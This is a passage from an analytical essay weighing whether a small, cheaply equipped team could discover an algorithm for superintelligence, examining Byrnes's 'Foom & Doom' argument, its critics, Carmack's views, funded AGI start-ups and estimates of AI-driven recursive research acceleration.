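Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute once hoped to be that small team. According to 1a3orn's *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, its website in 2006 asked for funding to create a self-improving AI. Founders with similar ambitions have since raised far more money.

Ilya Sutskever, an author of the first two GPT papers and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Reuters reported that September that the company had ten employees and had raised $1 billion, which it would spend on computing power and hiring. The total came to $100 million per employee and would rent 10,000 chips for more than five years at $2 an hour each. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever put the total raised at $3 billion. The company had not released a model by then. He argued that testing an idea doesn't take the largest computers,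 and pointed out that the transformer's inventors used 8 to 64 chips.

John Carmack founded Keen Technologies, which raised $20 million in 2022, and Richard Sutton joined him the next year. In May 2025 Carmack showed a robot that plays Atari games by watching the screen through a camera and moving a real joystick. It is a serious experiment in real-time learning, but a long way from general intelligence. François Chollet, who designed the ARC reasoning puzzles, and Mike Knoop started Ndea in January 2025 to combine neural networks with program search. By the end of 2025 neither company had released a system that competed with the leading language models.

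Former OpenAI executive Mira Murati started Thinking Machines Lab with about thirty people, and the company raised about $2 billion in 2025. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers adapt open models that other companies have trained.

These laboratories are young, and a company whose idea worked might prefer to keep quiet, so their silence is only weak evidence that they have failed. Their budgets are more informative. Safe Superintelligence has kept a small staff but raised billions of dollars, so even a founder who doubts that research needs the largest computers has wanted a great deal of money for computing. The smaller teams that did release strong models, at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Upstage, were improving the transformer, a design that other people had already shown would work.

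### Agents in place of staff

AI agents could reduce the number of people a laboratory needs. In Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment of 2026, agents completed about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. To do the same, a person would have had to start a run every two minutes, day and night. But the runs still used about 42 chips for the whole period.

Agents cut costs most when each trial is small. Suppose a researcher costs $800 a day and needs a day to set up and interpret one trial, while an agent does the same work for $8. Both prices are guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

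| Size of the trial | Compute | Total with a researcher | Total with an agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes on one chip | $0.17 | $800 | $8 | 98-fold |
| 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | $700 | $1,500 | $708 | about half |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $22 million | $22 million | $22 million | almost none |

A laboratory with agents but few chips can test many small ideas, but it will miss those that help only at large scale. Agents might also choose better experiments, which would reduce the compute needed as well as the labour, but Prime Intellect's small improvement on the human record is only modest evidence for this.

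Agents may also take over much of the work on data, failures and testing. If they did nine tenths of the labour on a project like Llama 3, the team would shrink from between 210 and 430 people to between 21 and 43, about the size of Upstage's core team. Renting chips for the final run would still cost about $53 million, and the agents' inference compute would add to that.

The small team would also need a source of agents. Prime Intellect's agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, which can use the same agents themselves and have far more chips for experiments. Hanson's reply about laptops applies here too, because a tool that everyone can rent gives a small team no lead. A few dozen people with good agents and $100 million might well match a leading model of 2024. To do it with one gaming graphics card, they would need an algorithm that learns with far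 less computing than the transformer does.

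## The case that an undiscovered algorithm would satisfy all four claims

Some researchers expect someone to find an algorithm that learns with so little computing. The transformer's history can't refute them, because the transformer is only one short algorithm and may not be the one earlier writers hoped for. Steven Byrnes makes the fullest current case in *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025. He guesses that the algorithm will arrive in 5 to 25 years, and expects a small group to then take it from obscurity to superintelligence (AI that outdoes people in nearly every field) in two years at most, possibly in a single training run.

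### Byrnes's argument, claim by claim

Byrnes does not count language models as AGI, since none of them could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. He believes none ever will be able to, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay. He offers the human brain, whose design has to fit in a small genome, as evidence that a better algorithm exists. The cortex, as he sees it, is one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units, and people have used that one design to develop farming, physics and rockets.

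He expects the new algorithm to reach human level with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to train the best models of 2022. This might take many months on a single gaming card, so he supposes that researchers would use about ten H100 chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Two weeks on ten chips is 3,360 chip-hours, or about $6,700 at the rental price used earlier. The 2 × 10²² FLOP figure is near the low end of estimates of the brain's compute over a human lifetime.

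He expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, or at most what fifteen people could do in two years. By contrast, he says the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence.

His main reason is the simple core. He adds that language models get their ability by imitating human text, so they improve quickly at first but level off near existing human knowledge. The new algorithm would have to learn without that help, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go from self-play. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond that took little more. He also thinks that once people understand the brain in outline, some 100,000 neuroscience papers will supply the details. He challenges anyone who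 expects slow progress to name an obstacle that would let the AI look impressive but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one himself.

| Claim | Byrnes's position | His grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes, or nearly ("simple(ish)") | The genome and the cortex |
| Easy to find | No; most of the work comes before the first impressive results | Decades of failed attempts |
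| Cheap to run | Yes, for training and for inference | Views about what the brain computes |
| Small team | Yes, after the first impressive results | The simple core, AlphaZero, the neuroscience papers |

So even the strongest current case does not include all four claims. Byrnes thinks the algorithm is hard to find, and the small team he describes does only the last part of the work.

His weakest step is to base the estimate of 30 person-years on the core being simple, since a short program can still take a lot of work to develop. The comparison with AlphaZero is better evidence because it concerns how much work remains after a system reaches human level, although Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

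Byrnes's case gains much more from the algorithm being cheap to run than from its being short. If a full-size test costs $6,700, a thousand of them cost under $7 million, against $22 billion for a thousand large transformer runs. A team with a nearly working algorithm could therefore try variants quickly. But the low cost also makes it harder to explain why nobody has found the algorithm yet. With computing per dollar improving 1.3-fold a year, the same test would have cost roughly $90,000 in 2016, which many laboratories could have afforded. The obstacle must therefore be a missing idea that cheap trials have not revealed, and Byrnes has no direct evidence that the last missing idea will be found before the first impressive result.

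### Objections and replies

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the central objection, that a simple core does not mean people get the resulting algorithms quickly. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but today's systems still took many years of research.

He also expects weaker versions of the algorithm to come first. If the finished version can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, then more than a year earlier someone with a far larger cluster should be able to train a less efficient version that automates much of AI research. He thinks progress would be slow because engineers would have to start with an algorithm a thousand times less efficient than the brain and improve it until it matched the brain. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation of human text, which would make it useful sooner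 and its improvement more gradual.

Byrnes doubted such a mixture would help. He imagined a student with a module in her brain that made her say whatever she had heard said in the same situation, and thought the module would hinder her understanding. Greenblatt answered that imitation need not work so crudely, and that developers only have to find some way of using the data.

They also disagreed about Go. Greenblatt estimated that ten times the compute moved programs like AlphaZero up by two to four standard deviations of human skill. (In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of players lie within one standard deviation of the average.) On that basis, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI in general, at the point where it matches the best people, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. The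 same climb of 5.5 standard deviations would then take

10^(5.5 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times the compute.

If human level cost $6,700, superhuman level would cost about $250 million, which a large company could pay at once but a basement team could not.

Byrnes replied that language models correspond to the older Go programs, and the new algorithm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison supports his own view. The older programs already played well, so by analogy language models would automate a good deal of human work before a new method beat the best people, and the new method would use a vast amount of computing to do so.

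Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small changes that must each be useful, the brain's algorithm may contain something like twenty separate innovations, each of which could be hard to discover. A third reader replied that engineers developed the steam engine in stages that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may find that nothing moves until the last piece is in place. Byrnes replied that an AI with only some of the pieces would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would call it impressive.

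That answer preserves his estimate by placing any long struggle before the period the estimate covers. It is consistent, and it matters to anyone hoping for a warning, but it leaves open how much total effort finding the algorithm would take.

Byrnes returned to the dispute in 2026 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He holds that people who try something in machine learning soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, while the opposing view is that thousands of person-years of small improvements add up to enormous gains. He thinks the history of language models mostly supports his view, because he finds only a modest gain from better learning algorithms since the transformer.

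His breakdown of nanochat's savings over GPT-2 illustrates this. After allowing for cheaper hardware, he suggests factors of about 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for fitting the software to the machines and 8 for better data. He says a brain-like algorithm would not need the improved data, and its small training runs would allow much faster testing. He describes these factors as one plausible split and the whole comparison as fairly weak evidence. The comparison is also weak because the people who found the fivefold gain in learning algorithms already had the transformer, whereas a newly invented algorithm would start with whatever mistakes its inventors had made.

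One commenter put the chance of the full basement scenario at about 3%. In that scenario, a team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. The same commenter gave about a 10% chance to a sudden algorithmic jump worth at least two years of normal progress, happening before AI can fully automate AI research. These are personal judgements, but the gap between them matters because a large jump could easily happen inside a large company.

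### Carmack's short program and his data centre

John Carmack agrees with Byrnes about the length of the program but disagrees about nearly everything else. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that AGI would likely take tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could conceivably write. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope. He thought researchers would later find clear forerunners of them in forgotten old papers.

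He did not think the program would be cheap to run. He expected a human-level AGI to need thousands of graphics chips at first, though the same machines might run 128 copies at once. Even a thousand chips would mean about eight per copy, compared with Byrnes's one. He guessed that an AGI might cost $1,000 an hour at first, and that a thousandfold improvement over the next couple of decades would bring this down to $1.

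Carmack rejected a fast takeoff for the same reason. Data centres take years to build, and nobody can rent thousands of well-connected chips at short notice. He thought an AGI spread across a million phones might work at a thousandth of the speed, because the phones would exchange data so slowly.

Carmack also expected the large team to come after the discovery. Once somebody has an AI that learns like a toddler with learning disabilities, he said, large numbers of engineers, cognitive scientists and educators can work on it. They could copy it, undo failed lessons and compare curricula. Carmack thus thinks one person might make the discovery and many would finish the job, while Byrnes expects many people to search for a long time before a few finish it quickly. Both accounts assume a short program, so its shortness can't settle which is right.

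### Whether researchers' limits explain the computing

Yudkowsky argues that AI developed in data centres instead of basements because researchers don't know how to build a mind with less computing, not because intelligence requires that much. This fits his older view that insight and computing can largely replace each other. His explanation is also compatible with training runs of any size, so their growth can't refute it.

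A proof that some ability needs a minimum amount of computing would refute this case for that ability. Nobody has such a proof for anything as loosely defined as general intelligence, and nobody has even proved that there is no shortcut for computing distant digits of π.

Failed attempts at a more efficient design are weaker evidence. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* listed several rivals of the transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, that match it but don't substantially beat it, and inferred that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader replied that the bottleneck might come from the approach these designs share. The reply is fair, because developers train all of them on large bodies of text by similar methods, so their similar performance is little evidence of how a different method would perform.

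Investment in AI is also evidence against the basement view. The commenter who gave the 3% figure noted that heavy investment was to be expected on the gradual view, while the basement view implied almost nothing about it. The commenter thought the spending should roughly halve the odds of the basement view. Someone 90% confident in it would drop to 82%, and someone at 50% would drop to 33%.

The best test would be to have better researchers look for the algorithm. If AI now needs so much compute because people don't know a better algorithm, then the compute needed for a given ability should fall steeply as knowledge improves, and most steeply once AI systems surpass people at research. Suppose such systems worked on the problem for several years, with ample chips for experiments, and reduced the compute only slightly. Yudkowsky could still say that they had missed something, but he could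 no longer blame human limits. So far the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly, which he can cite as evidence, although part of the fall comes from better data and from advantages that grow with scale.

### What each forecast needs

Forecasters disagree about sudden takeoff, secret projects and the spread of AGI, and these outcomes depend on different claims.

| Forecast | What it needs | What it can do without |
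|---|---|---|
| Sudden local takeoff | A fast last stage of discovery, and running costs low enough for hardware the project can get at once | Short code; an easy start to the search |
| Secret small project | Few people and little hardware at every stage, including the failed experiments | Short code |
| Wide spread of the recipe | A finished recipe that is short and cheap to copy | Cheap discovery; a small original team |
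| Wide spread of working AGI | The same, and cheap training or freely available weights | Cheap discovery; a small original team |

The sudden jump that Bostrom described could come from a program of ten million lines, but not from one of two hundred lines if each improvement took a year of training. The jump could also come from an algorithm that needs a lot of hardware. A company with 700,000 chips could easily run an algorithm that needs a thousand, so an algorithm with moderate hardware needs might give its discoverer a sudden lead, but only if the discoverer already had many chips. Byrnes assumes that much less hardware is needed, and expects that existing chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level minds.

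Secrecy is more demanding, because one expensive stage is enough to reveal a project. A few people may design an algorithm quietly and then need a cluster that investors, chip suppliers and the power company know about. A government could pay for such a cluster and hide its purpose, but that would no longer be a basement project.

The spread of an algorithm depends least on how people found it. Carmack remarked that anyone could steal the code for AGI because all of it would fit on a thumb drive, but that the thief would still need a suitable data centre and a curriculum to teach the system. By Byrnes's estimate, the thief would need about ten chips. He expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. He concludes that it would help only a little if governments knew where every giant data centre was and what code it ran.

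Since a short recipe is easy to leak, a takeoff stays local only if it finishes before the recipe leaks. Byrnes thinks a group far ahead of the others could slow down for safety tests if it kept excellent secrecy, but that this would give it months at best.

### Whether automated researchers would make discovery fast

Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff even if AI does none of the research. Many people who expect one from language models count on AI researchers instead. Byrnes explains the difference with a rough formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

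rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance,

where optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the AI and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Byrnes expects the new algorithm to have low recalcitrance. The others expect high and rising recalcitrance, and an effort that rises faster still.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the second idea in a form that people can measure. They ask whether progress could keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and more research produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if

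(return to research) × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1.

They estimate the return to research as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort both seem to triple each year, so the ratio is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) raises the index by about 6.5 points, so each point would have to raise research productivity by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. They estimate from engineers' reported speed-ups that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared.

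On these numbers the loop has a strength of 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59. A 1% gain in algorithms leads to a further gain of 0.59%, then 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The feedback more than doubles the effect of new people and chips, but it fades without them.

The estimate of algorithmic progress matters a great deal here. Cunningham and colleagues list several, and the table keeps their other values fixed.

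| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the largest scale | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 7% |

The two lowest rates come from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that progress depends on scale. At the highest rate, a 9% gain per point would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise every threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's AI spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in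 late August.

The 9% is also uncertain because it comes from people's reports of their own speed, and faster programming is only part of faster research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but neither that figure nor the 9% measures how often people have good new ideas.

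Experiments may limit research more than labour does. Suppose that a third of research spending goes on people, in line with one estimate in the paper, and that AI multiplies their labour by a thousand while the number of chips for experiments stays the same.

| How labour and experiments combine | Gain in research from 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|
| Each can fully replace the other | about 330-fold |
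| Each partly makes up for the other (labour^⅓ × compute^⅔) | 10-fold |
| Every trial needs a fixed amount of both | none, if experiments already limit progress |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier tried to measure which case is closest to the truth from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

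Agents may also speed up only some kinds of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) responds to the common remark that AI takes only the low-hanging fruit by comparing an agent to an apple-picking robot, which can fill many baskets without ever reaching the top of the tree. Cunningham and Shetty expect the largest gains where a result takes little compute to check, as when engineers make a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in the search for better architectures. If two parts of a computation take equal compute and agents cut one to almost nothing, the total falls only by half. Progress would speed up, then stall until agents could also improve the other part. Checking a new learning algorithm takes about as much compute as any check in the field, unless training it takes as little as Byrnes supposes.

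DeepSeek offers some evidence on how much AI can improve without more chips. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3.1 405B took about eleven times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3, on more powerful chips, but adds that DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at scale. Forethought says that such improvements can support an argument for or against an explosion driven by software alone. Many more of them may be available to anyone who already owns the hardware, which would favor an explosion, or they may have made past progress look less dependent on hardware than it was, which would count against one.

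Two researchers who worked on the economics paper wrote a note in July for METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks in data, compute or experiments, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. However, their model describes systems like today's, in which a serious test costs a great deal.

Byrnes's algorithm would nearly remove the limit on experiments. OpenAI's 2024 computing budget for research and development would pay for about 750,000 training runs at $6,700 each, enough to keep a great many automated researchers busy. Those researchers would still need a first version of the algorithm to improve. Byrnes doubts that language models will supply it, but expects them to help the people searching for it, much as search engines and code libraries do.
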